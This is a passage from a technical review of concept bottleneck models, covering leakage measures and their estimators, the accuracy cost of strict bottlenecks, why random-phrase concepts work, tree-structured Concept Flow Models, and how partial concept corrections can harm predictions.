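| 0 | 0 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 0 | 1 | raised | raised |
| 1 | 0 | unchanged | raised |
| 1 | 1 | raised | unchanged |

The first score alone reveals C₁ and V, and V is unrelated to the label. The second alone reveals C₂ and a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the label is. CTL is therefore zero for both concepts. The two adjustments are independent of each other, so ICL is zero, and neither score helps predict the other's concept, so OIS is zero too. But the two scores together reveal U, which is 1 exactly when one score is raised and the other isn't.

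Training may rarely produce such a tidy code. A more likely problem is that many tiny leaks add up. Suppose each of 112 noisy scores shifts by a tenth of its noise's standard deviation when U = 1. A guess at U from one score is correct only 52% of the time, and the score carries about 0.002 bits about U, far too little to notice. If the noise is independent across scores, a guess from all 112 is correct 70% of the time.

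Makonnen and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the whole set of scores at once. They define leakage as

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C),

the information that the predicted scores provide about the label to someone who already knows all the true concepts. It is 1 bit in the two-bit example and also in the example with V. It is 1 bit, too, if the encoder outputs U instead of C, a case in which CTL is zero.

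This measure can also miss leakage. Because the scores come from the image, I(Y;Ĉ|C) can't exceed I(Y;X|C), which is zero for a complete concept set. CUB's voted concepts nearly determine the species, so the measure would be almost zero on the full set, even if the wing-colour score revealed the species by itself. CTL would be high in that case. The two results differ because the measures define leakage differently, so better estimates wouldn't remove the difference.

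### Estimating information from examples

To estimate I(Y;Ĉ|C), Makonnen and colleagues train two classifiers to predict the label, one from the true concepts alone and the other from the true concepts and the predicted scores. Each classifier's average log loss on new examples estimates the entropy of the label given that classifier's inputs, and the difference between the two losses is the estimated leakage.

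A classifier's expected log loss can be too high but never too low. The method therefore overstates leakage if the first classifier is poor and understates it if the second is poor. The second has more inputs and can overfit them, which can make the estimate negative even though true leakage never is.

Makonnen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which they controlled how much extra information the scores held. They varied the number of examples from 500 to 10,000, the number of concepts between 50 and 200, and the amount of noise. In nearly all settings, estimated leakage fell as they reduced the true leakage. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable classifier. A random forest often gave negative estimates, which sometimes barely changed when the true leakage did. These tests show that the measure usually changes in the same direction as the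 true leakage, but not that its values in bits are correct.

In a preliminary test on trained soft joint models, again with artificial data, estimated leakage fell as the weight on the concept loss rose. Makonnen and colleagues also suggest dividing leakage by I(Y;X|C) to get the proportion of the missing information that has leaked. That ratio is undefined when the concept set is complete.

Parisini and colleagues use the Kraskov–Stögbauer–Grassberger estimator, which estimates mutual information from the distances between each example and its nearest neighbours. Its bias grows with the number of dimensions, so it is better suited to single scores than to the 16-number vectors of a concept embedding model or to all 112 CUB scores at once.

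A more basic difficulty is that most networks are deterministic and output continuous numbers. If each of CUB's 4,796 training images gets a slightly different score, the score identifies the image, and counting exact values gives I(X;Ĉ) = log₂ 4,796, or 12.2 bits, whatever the network has learned. Adding noise avoids this. So does grouping similar values or smoothing the distribution, but the result then depends on how coarse the grouping or smoothing is.

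The same problem affects information about the label. Scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 have a CTL of 0.5, and so do scores of 0.001, 0.002, 0.998 and 0.999, because exact mutual information ignores the distances between values. An estimator with limited resolution would detect the leak in the first set but miss it in the second. Whether the second leak matters depends on how finely the label predictor can distinguish scores.

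Estimators that rely on a helper model can also miss information altogether. With a Gaussian helper, the CLUB estimate that Zabounidis and colleagues used would overlook a residual with these values:

- When C = 0, R is −1 or 1, each half of the time.
- When C = 1, R is 0 half of the time, and −√2 or √2 a quarter of the time each.

R has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for both values of C, so the best Gaussian helper predicts the same distribution for each, and the CLUB estimate is exactly zero. But R determines C, so I(C;R) is 1 bit.

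During training, a network can lower its penalty either by removing information or by putting it in a form that the estimator misses, and the loss doesn't favour removal. An estimate from the method used in training is therefore weak evidence of how much information remains, and a new estimate from a different, more flexible method is better. Zabounidis and colleagues' tests with random concepts are also useful because they don't use an estimator.

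### Information that the model does not use

A score can contain extra information that never affects the prediction, and some information can affect the prediction without passing through the scores. *Measuring What Matters* shows both cases with artificial images of robots. The task is to tell two types of robot apart by their body parts, using a rule the researchers set. The concepts were ones an annotator might list after seeing a sample of robots, and they missed some of the foot shapes in the test images.

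The benchmark also tests a model's dependence on leakage. It intervenes by replacing each of the model's concept predictions with the same prediction rounded to yes or no. The model's answer for each concept stays the same, so any loss of accuracy must come from information that the rounding removed. The last column gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots that received an intervention.

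| Model | CTL | ICL | Change with own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 |
| Energy-based model | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 |

The energy-based model has almost no leakage by either score, but only because it predicts the label from the image, without using its concept scores, until someone intervenes. The ordinary model has a CTL well above zero but loses no accuracy, so its label predictor, which learned from the true concept labels, does not seem to use the extra information. The leakage scores come from a single training run, but these two mismatches follow from how the models work.

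The own-answers test also measures more than leakage, because rounding 0.6 to 1 removes legitimate uncertainty about the concept along with any other information in the number. It is still more specific than the comparison in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* between accuracy with a model's own concepts and accuracy with every true concept. Substituting true values corrects the model's mistakes as well as removing leaked information, and a large gain in accuracy from the corrections can hide the loss from removing the leak.

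The concept embedding model also shows that a model can contain information it barely uses. For robots whose foot type was missing from the training data, a classifier trained on such robots could recover the foot shape from the model's vectors with at least 99% accuracy. A classifier trained on the familiar foot types was right 30% to 90% of the time on these robots, depending on the training run. The model's own label predictor, which also learned from familiar types, made little use of the information. Mutual information would still count all of it, because the measure doesn't depend on how hard the information is to extract.

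Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025), in *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, say leakage occurs when relevant information does not support a decision, and they measure it with the Irrelevant Concept Contribution. They report that models can match the best accuracy on common data sets using only relevant concepts that contribute positively to the decision. The measure would catch a classifier that identified a bird from an unrelated concept, but it seems less suited to detecting extra information inside a relevant concept's score. In the two-bit example, C is the only concept and is relevant, so U cannot pass through an irrelevant one.

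None of these scores measures whether a concept prediction comes from the right part of the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) tested this by altering images, and OIS and NIS detected no impurity in models that failed. Both scores compare predictions only with the true concepts, so they can't distinguish a wing-colour prediction based on the wing from an equally accurate one based on the head.

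### Training on the score

Moreau and colleagues turn CTL into a training loss. Their model, f-CBM, classifies text or pairs of text and images. For each concept, it adds the penalty

[(Î(Ĉᵢ;Y) − Î(Cᵢ;Y)) / H(Y)]²,

where Î is an estimate of mutual information. CTL itself treats a negative difference as zero, but this version also penalises a score that carries too little information about the label. The weight on the penalty rises gradually during training so that the model can learn the concepts first.

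The estimate has to change smoothly with the scores so that training can use its gradient. Moreau and colleagues therefore replace each score with a small Gaussian bump and add the bumps up to estimate one distribution for all examples and one for each class. The information is large when the class distributions differ from the overall one.

A Kolmogorov–Arnold layer also replaces the linear label predictor. For each class, it passes each concept score through a separate learned curve and adds up the results. This makes the predictor more flexible, so training is less likely to distort the encoder's scores. On N24News, a set of news articles with photographs, adding the penalty lowered CTL from 0.279 to 0.075, while task accuracy fell only from 98.18% to 97.97%. Changing the predictor lowered CTL from 0.208 to 0.145 and halved the concept error.

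Moreau and colleagues compared f-CBM with an independently trained model. These are their results with the smaller of two base networks.

| Data set | Independent: accuracy | Independent: CTL | f-CBM: accuracy | f-CBM: CTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 86.6% | 0.028 | 90.6% | 0.005 |
| DBpedia | 97.3% | 0.027 | 99.2% | 0.003 |
| N24News | 97.3% | 0.027 | 97.7% | 0.005 |
| CUB, 15 species | 66.2% | 0.032 | 79.3% | 0.026 |

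By this measure, f-CBM leaks less than the independent model, whose encoder was not trained on the task, and it is also more accurate. But the comparison favours f-CBM, because it was trained to lower CTL and the independent model was not. With the larger base network, f-CBM leaked more than the independent model on CUB (0.045 against 0.025).

A low leakage score could also reflect the limits of the estimator. The bumps get narrower as the number of examples grows, but with 1,000 examples their width is still about 0.27 times the standard deviation of the scores. For scores of 0.001, 0.002, 0.998 and 0.999, that is about 0.13, which is too wide to separate 0.001 from 0.002. The estimator would give a CTL of zero where the exact value is 0.5.

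Leakage could also be spread over several scores. The example with V wouldn't work in f-CBM, because a sum of separate curves can't compute whether exactly one of two scores is raised. But such a sum can easily add up many small leaks, and the penalty hardly responds to any one of them.

The reference point is also questionable. Moreau and colleagues had no human ratings for the news concepts, so they used pretrained models to measure how similar each text and image was to each concept's name, and treated these similarity values as the true concepts. The values may already contain information about the article's topic that the concept's name doesn't suggest, and the penalty allows the predicted scores to contain just as much.

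After such training, a low CTL shows that the optimisation worked, but other evidence is needed to show that leakage fell. ICL also fell, although the loss did not include it. This is some support, but Moreau and colleagues had found that the two scores rise and fall together. Interventions are a better check. On N24News, f-CBM was the only model that kept improving as interventions replaced more predictions with the reference values. The independent model improved at first, then levelled off and got slightly worse. If f-CBM had relied heavily on hidden information, replacing its predictions should have lowered its accuracy.

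The CUB result is harder to interpret. f-CBM was 13 points more accurate than the independent model, although its concept error was higher (0.200 against 0.121). The advantage could come from the more flexible predictor, from information that CTL doesn't detect, or from joint training, which lets the predictor adapt to the encoder's mistakes. The intervention results don't show which explanation is right, because they cover only N24News, where f-CBM's advantage was less than half a point.

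## How much accuracy a strict bottleneck costs

A strict bottleneck gives the label predictor the named concepts and nothing else. The price is easiest to calculate for log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that a predictor assigns to the correct label, averaged over examples. A predictor that receives the true concepts C and outputs probabilities q(y|c) has an expected log loss of

H(Y|C) + E[KL(p(y|c) ‖ q(y|c))].

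Espinosa Zarlenga uses this standard decomposition to justify the full-intervention loss. The KL term is the predictor's own error, which is zero for the best possible predictor. The lowest achievable loss is therefore H(Y|C) from the concepts and, by the same argument, H(Y|X) from the input. If the concepts add nothing to what the input reveals about the label, H(Y|X) equals H(Y|X,C), and the price of the bottleneck is

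H(Y|C) − H(Y|X) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C) = I(Y;X|C).

In the two-bit example, a strict bottleneck raises the log loss from 0 to 1 bit. A predictor that uses the whole input always gives the correct label a probability of 1, but the best predictor that uses only C gives each of two labels a probability of one half.

The condition fails for the voted CUB labels, which mark a bird's wings as black even when they aren't visible in the photograph. The difference is then I(Y;X|C) − I(Y;C|X), which can be negative. In Zabounidis and colleagues' experiments, a label predictor given the voted labels predicted the right species 99% of the time, while no model given only the photographs exceeded 79%.

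A deployed model must predict Y from its own concept scores, Ĉ. Because these scores come only from the input X, the lowest loss from Ĉ exceeds the lowest loss from X by I(Y;X|Ĉ) without any further condition. This gap reflects both the encoder's mistakes and the missing concepts, and leakage reduces it. In the two-bit example, the four-valued score reduces it to zero.

### Bits and percentage points

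Accuracy depends only on whether the top guess is right, so losing the same number of bits can lower accuracy by very different amounts. In the two-bit example, losing 1 bit lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points, the largest drop one bit can cause when the input determines the label. If the concepts instead determine the label for three-quarters of images and leave 16 equally likely labels for the rest, the average loss is still 1 bit (a quarter of 4 bits), but accuracy is 0.75 + 0.25/16, or 76.6%, a drop of about 23 points.

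Concepts can also omit information about the label without lowering accuracy. Suppose a yes-or-no label is "yes" 90% of the time for half the images and 60% of the time for the other half, and the concepts carry no information about which half an image is in. The lowest possible log loss is 0.72 bits when predicting from the image and 0.81 bits when predicting from the concepts. In both cases, the best guess is "yes" for every image, so accuracy is 75%.

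### From 112 concepts to 22

In 2020, Koh and colleagues compared bottleneck models with unconstrained networks and found an accuracy gap only in bird classification, where the bottleneck models scored two to seven percentage points lower. Missing concepts can explain little of this gap, because the 112 concepts, labeled by majority vote within each species, nearly determine the species. Most of the gap probably came from errors in predicting the concepts.

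Espinosa Zarlenga varied the number of CUB concepts used to train models with soft scores. Using fewer concepts reduced accuracy most in models that restrict leakage, such as independently trained ones. With 22 concepts, the independent model was only 47.6% accurate. Jointly trained models can compensate for missing concepts through leakage.

Missing information explains only part of that fall, since Marcou and colleagues reached 84.9% accuracy with the true values of 22 such concepts. Mistakes also do more harm in a small set, because it has less redundancy. If an encoder gets each concept right 95% of the time, with independent errors, it gets all 22 right only 32% of the time. It almost never gets all 112 right, but most pairs of species differ in many of the 112, so a few mistakes seldom make one species look like another.

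Espinosa Zarlenga asks researchers to report how their models perform as concept sets become less complete. These results would be more informative if researchers also reported the accuracy of a predictor given the true concepts, since the gap between the two would show how much of the accuracy loss comes from wrongly predicted concepts.

### Why one penalty costs accuracy and another raises it

Almudévar and colleagues found that penalising information in the concept scores lowers accuracy, while Galliamov and colleagues found that it raises accuracy. These are the label accuracies, in percent, that Almudévar and colleagues report at three penalty strengths.

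| Model | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 99.9 | 100.0 | 73.8 | 77.6 | 91.1 |
| Weak penalty | 92.7 | 100.0 | 72.4 | 78.3 | 90.6 |
| Medium penalty | 46.0 | 32.2 | 70.8 | 77.4 | 90.1 |
| Strong penalty | 24.9 | 30.1 | 70.5 | 73.5 | 88.7 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 24.2 | 29.7 | 68.9 | 75.5 | 89.9 |

The first two data sets, both of artificial scenes, give the clearest evidence that lost information lowers accuracy. In MPI3D, the label is an object's shape, and the researchers kept only images in which the concepts and the object's horizontal position, which was not a concept, together determine the shape. Every model predicted the concepts perfectly on both data sets, so concept errors can't explain the drop in accuracy. The strong penalty also led to almost the same accuracy as the hard model, which enforces the bottleneck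 differently, so both are probably close to the highest accuracy the concepts allow.

On Shapes3D, accuracy fell only when the penalty removed nearly all the leakage. The weak penalty cut the Uncertainty Reduction Ratio for the missing factors from 18.1% to 2.5% with no loss of accuracy. The medium penalty cut it to 0.2%, and accuracy collapsed. A label predictor can evidently make full use of very little leaked information.

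The two groups used concept sets that differed in completeness. Almudévar and colleagues used concepts from 12 of 27 attribute groups for CUB and 20 of 85 concepts for AwA2. Galliamov and colleagues used all 112 voted CUB concepts. For this set I(Y;X|C) is close to zero, meaning that the image adds little information about the label beyond the concepts, so even a strict penalty would have had little of that information to remove. Their penalty is also less strict, because in its ideal form it does not remove information that helps to predict the label, even if no concept covers it. They also trained models on half of CUB's concepts, but reported impurity scores for these and not accuracy, so it is unclear whether their accuracy gain extends to incomplete sets.

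The baselines differed too. Galliamov and colleagues' ordinary soft joint model was 70.8% accurate on CUB after 100 passes through the data. Almudévar and colleagues' ordinary model reached 77.6% with fewer concepts, but it had 250 passes and a more flexible label predictor. The penalty that raised accuracy was therefore added to the weaker baseline. The unconstrained networks differed even more, at 91.9% in Galliamov and colleagues' paper and 77.4% in Almudévar and colleagues'. The best regularised model is 14 points less accurate than the first of these networks, though an ordinary concept bottleneck already matches the second.

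Better generalisation and lost information can both be at work in the same model. For a label predictor q that receives the scores Ĉ, the expected log loss on new data exceeds H(Y|X) by

I(Y;X|Ĉ) + E[KL(p(y|ĉ) ‖ q(y|ĉ))].

The first term is the information about the label that is missing from the scores. The second is the predictor's own error, including any from overfitting. A penalty can increase the first and reduce the second, so the total depends on which changes more. On MPI3D, the first term clearly dominates. The full CUB set has little missing information and only about 24 training photographs per species, so reduced overfitting could well matter more there.

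This explanation fits both results, but neither paper estimates the two terms separately. Galliamov and colleagues still found a gain with a smaller image network, where the soft joint model improved from 68.3% to 70.1% with the bounded loss and to 70.3% with the estimator-based loss. Training ten times longer reduced the gains but did not remove them. The gain also varied between two sets of CUB results. The hard joint model with the estimator-based loss scored 65.5% in the main results but 64.7% in the second set, slightly below the plain model's 65.0% in that set.

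Neither paper rules out the possibility that the gains come from noise in the regularised models' scores. This also makes it hard to interpret the 0.7-point gain on CUB from Almudévar and colleagues' weak penalty, and that gain is about as large as the variation between runs. A better comparison would train a model with each penalty, and a noisy model with no penalty, on the same complete and incomplete concept sets. If the explanation here is right, the strict penalty should reduce accuracy much more on the incomplete set than on the complete one.

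### Naming more concepts

Another way to make up for missing information is to name more concepts, often using a language model. In LaBo, a language model lists visual features of each class, such as "pointed ears" for cats. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, then scores each image by its similarity to each phrase, so nobody has to annotate the images with concepts. A linear classifier predicts the class from these scores.

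With sparse autoencoders, researchers find the concepts first and name them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild another network's features from a few active entries in a long list. Researchers then look for a phrase that describes each entry. Rao and colleagues built a concept model this way in 2024, and Espinosa Zarlenga lists it among the label-free models that were still less accurate than opaque networks. Even a small accuracy gap would be weak evidence that the names were right, because the autoencoder is trained to keep as much of the original features as possible.

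In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) measured the remaining accuracy gap between models using generated concepts and a linear probe, a linear classifier applied directly to the image features. All models used the same fixed CLIP features, 512 numbers per image. Wang and Paschke also replaced the concepts with nonsense phrases of one to five random English words. All figures are percentages of correct labels.

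| Data set | Number of concepts | Linear probe | Generated concepts | Random phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 94.6 | 90.9 | 89.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 77.5 | 71.0 | 68.5 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 202 | 95.0 | 84.6 | 79.2 |
| CUB | 400 | 71.7 | 65.1 | 52.2 |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 75.3 | 69.9 | 68.8 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 73.0 | 72.9 | 72.8 |

With generated concepts, the model was four to ten points less accurate than the probe on the first five data sets and equally accurate on ImageNet. But the fixed features also limit the probe, which reached 71.7% on CUB, about 20 points below the fully trained network of Galliamov and colleagues. A concept model that matches the probe may therefore still be far from the best possible accuracy.

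The results for random phrases are more troubling. On ImageNet, a thousand meaningless phrases worked as well as a thousand relevant ones.

### Why nonsense concepts work

Each concept score measures how far an image's feature vector points in the direction of a phrase. Suppose the vector has only two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and z₁ alone separates cats from dogs. Let the two concepts be "vehicle body paint", with direction (1, 1), and "side doors", with direction (1, −1). Leaving out the scaling of the vectors, the scores are

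s₁ = z₁ + z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − z₂.

A linear classifier can compute (s₁ + s₂)/2 = z₁ and separate the animals perfectly, whatever the concepts are called. Wang and Paschke found something similar in a real model, where these two phrases were among the most active concepts for a photograph of a cat.

If the feature vector has d numbers, its scores along any d linearly independent directions are enough to recover it exactly, so the bottleneck doesn't reduce accuracy even if every concept is irrelevant. Wang and Paschke argue informally that if a linear classifier can separate the classes in the original features, it very probably still can after the features are projected onto a number of random directions proportional to d.

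Far fewer than d random phrases were enough for most of the accuracy on CIFAR-10. The model was right 63% of the time with 8 phrases, 84% with 32, 90% with 64 and 93% with 512. Mahinpei and colleagues had shown the same effect on handwritten digits in 2021, using random planes.

Concept names mattered more on CUB, where generated concepts were 13 points better than random phrases. The concept list for CUB was shorter than the feature vector, and the differences between classes were subtle.

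### Splitting the bottleneck into a tree

Concept Flow Models limit this effect by replacing one long list with several short ones, arranged in a tree.

1. An algorithm averages the CLIP features of each class and groups similar classes into a tree. In most of the experiments, Wang and Paschke pruned it to four branching points.
2. A language model proposes concepts for each class, and a sparse classifier selects the most useful ones for each branching point.
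3. At each branching point, the model scores only the concepts assigned to it and converts a weighted sum of the scores into a probability for each branch.
4. The probability of a class is the product of the branch probabilities on the way to it, adjusted by a learned factor for that class.

To classify a cat, the model first separates animals from vehicles and then narrows down the kind of animal. A concept such as "side doors" in the vehicle part of the tree can't affect the choice between a cat and a dog.

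Each branching point has to decide from its own concepts, so with random phrases each would need a number of phrases proportional to d. A tree with m branching points would therefore need about m times as many phrases as a flat list. This is consistent with the CIFAR-10 results, where a tree with four branching points was 76% accurate with 64 random phrases in total, compared with 90% for the flat model. With 64 phrases at each branching point, the tree reached 89%. When the total was held at 60, accuracy fell from 88% with one branching point to 54% with nine.

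Generated concepts did not have the same problem. The last two columns show the average number of concepts that meaningfully affect each class.

| Data set | Tree, random phrases | Tree, generated concepts | Concepts used per class, flat | Concepts used per class, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.5% | 91.6% | 58 | 7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.0% | 72.3% | 184 | 55 |
| UCF101 | 72.8% | 84.6% | 191 | 46 |
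| CUB | 47.1% | 65.7% | 358 | 109 |
| TinyImageNet | 64.9% | 70.8% | 369 | 92 |
| ImageNet | 69.6% | 72.9% | 868 | 339 |

The tree was about as accurate as the flat model with generated concepts and used far fewer concepts for each class. Branching itself reduced accuracy very little. When Wang and Paschke let each branching point use the CLIP features directly, accuracy was within a point of the linear probe on all three data sets. Most of the remaining gap therefore comes from having too few concepts, or the wrong ones, at each branching point.

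Some of the gap between generated and random concepts comes from how Wang and Paschke chose the concepts, though they treat it as evidence that the tree relies on meaning. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, generated concepts picked at random gave the tree 81% accuracy, only about five points more than nonsense phrases. Selecting the concepts that best predicted the classes raised this to 92%. On CUB, accuracy was 47% with nonsense phrases, 58% with generated concepts picked at random, and 66% with selected ones, so meaning seems to have mattered more there.

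The protection also weakens as the concept lists grow. On ImageNet, the tree had five branching points with about 200 concepts each, and accuracy with nonsense phrases came within about three percentage points of accuracy with real concepts. The tree restricts which scores can affect a decision, but each score is an unrounded number that can carry information unrelated to the concept it is named after. For a photograph of a clean and jerk, a weightlifting move, one of the most active concepts was "child-sized cleaning tool", which Wang and Paschke suspect came from the word "clean".

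## Whether correcting a concept still improves the prediction

People who use a concept bottleneck expect that correcting a wrong concept will improve the label prediction, or at least not make it worse. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, by Verghese, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, gives a measure of how badly this can fail. Let L(S) be a model's average task loss after someone replaces the scores of the concepts in a set S with their true values and leaves everything else alone, including the residual. The intervention harm of S is

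harm(S) = L(S) − L(∅),

where L(∅) is the loss with no corrections. A positive value means that the corrections made predictions worse on average.

Few people would check all 112 CUB concepts for every photograph, so Verghese and colleagues distinguish harm after someone has corrected every concept (endpoint harm) from harm after someone has corrected only some (partial harm). *Measuring What Matters* makes a similar distinction by limiting how many concepts a person may correct in each test.

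Correcting some of a model's concepts can make its prediction worse even when correcting all of them does not. The label predictor for knees in the first section computed severity as 0.5 + 1.0 × (bone spur) + 1.5 × (joint narrowing). Suppose a knee has narrowing but no spur, so its severity is 2.0, and the encoder outputs 0.9 for spur and 0.4 for narrowing. The prediction is 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 2.0, which is right because the two mistakes cancel. The prediction falls to 1.1 if a radiologist corrects only the spur, rises to 2.9 if they correct only the narrowing, and returns to 2.0 if they correct both. If an encoder often made this pair of mistakes, correcting only one of them would often make the prediction worse, even without any leakage or residual.

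Correcting concepts can also make some right predictions wrong, even when overall accuracy rises. In a test from *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), raising the scores of concepts that were present increased accuracy on CUB from 76.5% to 83.2%. The change fixed 61% of the wrong predictions (about 830 of the 5,794 test photographs) but spoiled 10% of the right ones (about 440). On ImageNet, the same kind of change fixed 41% of the wrong predictions and spoiled only 2.7% of the right ones.

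### Predictors that adapt to mistakes

A label predictor trained on the encoder's output can learn to compensate for the encoder's consistent errors. If the encoder never scores a real bone spur above 0.7, the predictor may learn to treat 0.7 as certain. A radiologist who then sets the score to 1 gives the predictor a value that was not in its training data.

*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* found that corrections generally worked best after independent training, in which the label predictor learns from the true concept values. On SkinCon, a set of skin-disease images, corrections increased the average task error of sequentially and jointly trained models, no matter which rule chose the concepts to correct. The paper suggests this happened because the bottleneck had too few concepts and because replacing soft scores with yes-or-no values hurt the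 predictions.

*TRACE* (2026), a model that assesses how brain tumours respond to treatment, trains its label predictor for corrections by replacing randomly chosen concept predictions with their true values, recalculating the measurements that depend on them, and penalising any difference between the predictions before and after the change. Removing this training reduced performance more than removing any other single part tested. But a correction is useful only if it can change a wrong prediction, so the task loss has to stop the penalty from teaching the model to ignore corrections.

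### When a correction spoils the residual

A residual can cause harm even if the label predictor is optimal for the uncorrected scores. Let C and U again be independent fair coin flips, but let the label be Y = C + 2U, so the unnamed bit U matters more. Suppose the residual layer computes R = Ĉ XOR U. The label predictor can then recover U as Ĉ XOR R, whether or not Ĉ is correct.

As in the earlier XOR example, correcting Ĉ while R stays fixed makes the label predictor get U wrong. The table shows every case where the encoder makes a mistake.

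| C | U | Ĉ | R | True label | Prediction before | Prediction after correcting Ĉ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The prediction is off by 1 before the correction and by 2 after it, so the squared error rises from 1 to 4. Whether the correction does harm depends on the label and the loss. With the earlier label, 2C + U, the same correction would leave the prediction off by 1 instead of 2. If only exact answers count, the correction makes no difference, because the prediction is wrong both before and after it.

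This bottleneck meets the localisation condition exactly. Given R, the score Ĉ provides 1 bit of information about the label, as much as the true concept provides on its own. The condition would fail if the label were U alone, because Ĉ would still provide 1 bit given R, while the true concept would provide none. Every correction of a wrong concept would then turn a right prediction into a wrong one.

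### How large the harm can be

Verghese and colleagues' main theorem uses the same residual, with the label Y = C + bU for some b greater than 1. Suppose the encoder gets C wrong with probability p, independently of C and U.

1. Before correction, the prediction is off by 1 whenever the encoder is wrong, so the average squared loss is p.
2. After correction, the prediction is off by b in the same cases, so the loss is b²p.
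3. The harm is (b² − 1)p, which can be made as large as desired by increasing b.

Localisation holds exactly throughout. Sufficiency falls short by the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p, because the true concept and the residual no longer determine U when the encoder may have been wrong. With p = 0.01, this shortfall is only 0.08 bits, but if b = 10, correcting the concept raises the average loss from 0.01 to 1.

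The harm is "arbitrarily large" only in absolute terms, because increasing b also spreads out the labels. With b = 10, the label has a variance of 25.25, so the harm of 0.99 is about 4% of it. In this construction the harm can never exceed 4p times the variance, so relative to the variance it does shrink as sufficiency improves. But the harm is averaged over all images, including those the encoder got right, where a correction changes nothing. On each image that needs correcting, the squared error rises from 1 to 100.

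A better label predictor could not fully repair this, because the correction overwrites the value of Ĉ that it needs to recover U. The model would have to keep the old value, recompute the residual or learn a different one. The full-intervention loss, which measures task loss with every concept corrected, favours R = U, which would reduce it to zero, over R = Ĉ XOR U, which leaves some uncertainty about U. However, this loss does not directly constrain what happens when only some of the concepts are corrected.

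### Penalising each harmful step

Verghese and colleagues therefore add a monotonic loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse. Let ℓ(S) be the task loss on one example after correcting the concepts in S. For the next correction, i, the penalty is

max(0, ℓ(S ∪ {i}) − ℓ(S)).

In the knee example, correcting the spur first raises the squared error from 0 to 0.81, a penalty of 0.81. Correcting the narrowing next lowers the error back to 0 and adds no penalty. If no step raises the average loss, no set of corrections can be harmful, whatever the order.

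With 50 concepts there are about 28 million billion possible steps, so training samples a few of them.

1. It chooses how many concepts are already correct, with every number from 0 to 49 equally likely.
2. It puts the concepts in a random order and corrects that many from the start of the list.
3. It corrects the next concept on the list and computes the penalty.

In the experiments, training did this five times per batch, and sampling more steps helped little. Choosing the number of corrections first is important because, if every subset of 50 concepts were equally likely, only about two in a billion would have five or fewer corrections, the range that matters most to users.

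The monotonic loss can change the residual and the label predictor but not the concept encoder, because training stops its gradient at the concept scores. Otherwise the model could lower this loss by distorting its concept predictions. When Verghese and colleagues let the gradient reach the concept encoder in their synthetic experiments, concept errors increased significantly.

The penalty can also fall in two undesirable ways. The predictions made before a correction can get worse, although the ordinary task loss works against this. Or the label predictor can make no use of the concepts, so correcting them has no effect. Low harm therefore doesn't show that corrections are useful.

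### How often harm occurs, and how much

Verghese and colleagues first trained 10,500 small hybrid models on synthetic data. Each model had five labelled concepts, but the task label also depended on 2 to 15 hidden concepts. Five concepts allow only 32 sets of corrections and 120 orders for making them, so the team could test every one. Without either intervention loss, 84% of the orders reached a set of corrections that harmed the prediction. With the full-intervention loss, correcting all five concepts helped, but correcting only some of them could still do harm. Adding the monotonic loss reduced the largest harm from partial correction by up to 99.7%. At moderate weights, the two losses changed task accuracy by at most 0.043 percentage points.

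Endpoint harm and the share of harmful orders both grew as the label depended more on the hidden concepts. The largest partial harm did not grow, which fits the knee example, where the harm comes from the encoder's mistakes and not from missing concepts.

For the main test on real images, they drew 80 different sets of 50 concepts from CUB's 312 attributes, using each photograph's original annotations. The sets varied in how much information they carried about the species. For each set, they trained three hybrid models with 32 residual units on the same fixed image features: one with neither loss, one with the full-intervention loss and one with both. They then corrected each model's concepts in the same 512 random orders.

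With the full-intervention loss alone, 91.2% of the orders passed through at least one harmful state. Adding the monotonic loss reduced this to 51.4%. Task accuracy was 77.9% with neither loss, 78.2% with only the full-intervention loss, and 78.1% with both.

These percentages overstate the problem, because an order counted as harmful if the average log loss rose by more than 0.00000001 at any of its 49 intermediate states. With the full-intervention loss alone, the largest partial harm averaged 0.0054 across the concept sets, an increase that would lower a label's probability from 50% to about 49.7%. With the monotonic loss, the average fell to 0.0004, which would lower the same probability to 49.98%.

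Correcting all 50 concepts brought just as little benefit. It increased the log loss by 0.0198 without either intervention loss and reduced it by 0.0019 with the full-intervention loss. A reduction of 0.0019 would raise a probability of 50% to about 50.1%. With the full-intervention loss, correcting every concept therefore improved the predictions very little on average, although larger gains and losses on individual photographs may cancel out.

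The corrections probably had so little effect for two reasons. First, the concept sets were very incomplete. A classifier given the true concepts still had 60% to 86% of the log loss of one given only each species' frequency. Second, the "true" values came from single crowdworkers. Such annotations had also reduced the accuracy of Zabounidis and colleagues' model without a residual, so some of the harm here may come from bad corrections.

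The full-intervention loss also raised the squared error of the concept predictions from 0.141 to 0.156, and adding the monotonic loss lowered it only to 0.146.

### Images unlike the training data

Corrections should help most when an image is degraded but a person can still read it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this on CUB photographs with specks of noise. The noise caused the leakage poisoning described earlier, in which the residual still reflects the noise after someone has corrected the concepts. The table shows species accuracy on the noisy photographs as the researchers corrected randomly chosen groups of concepts.

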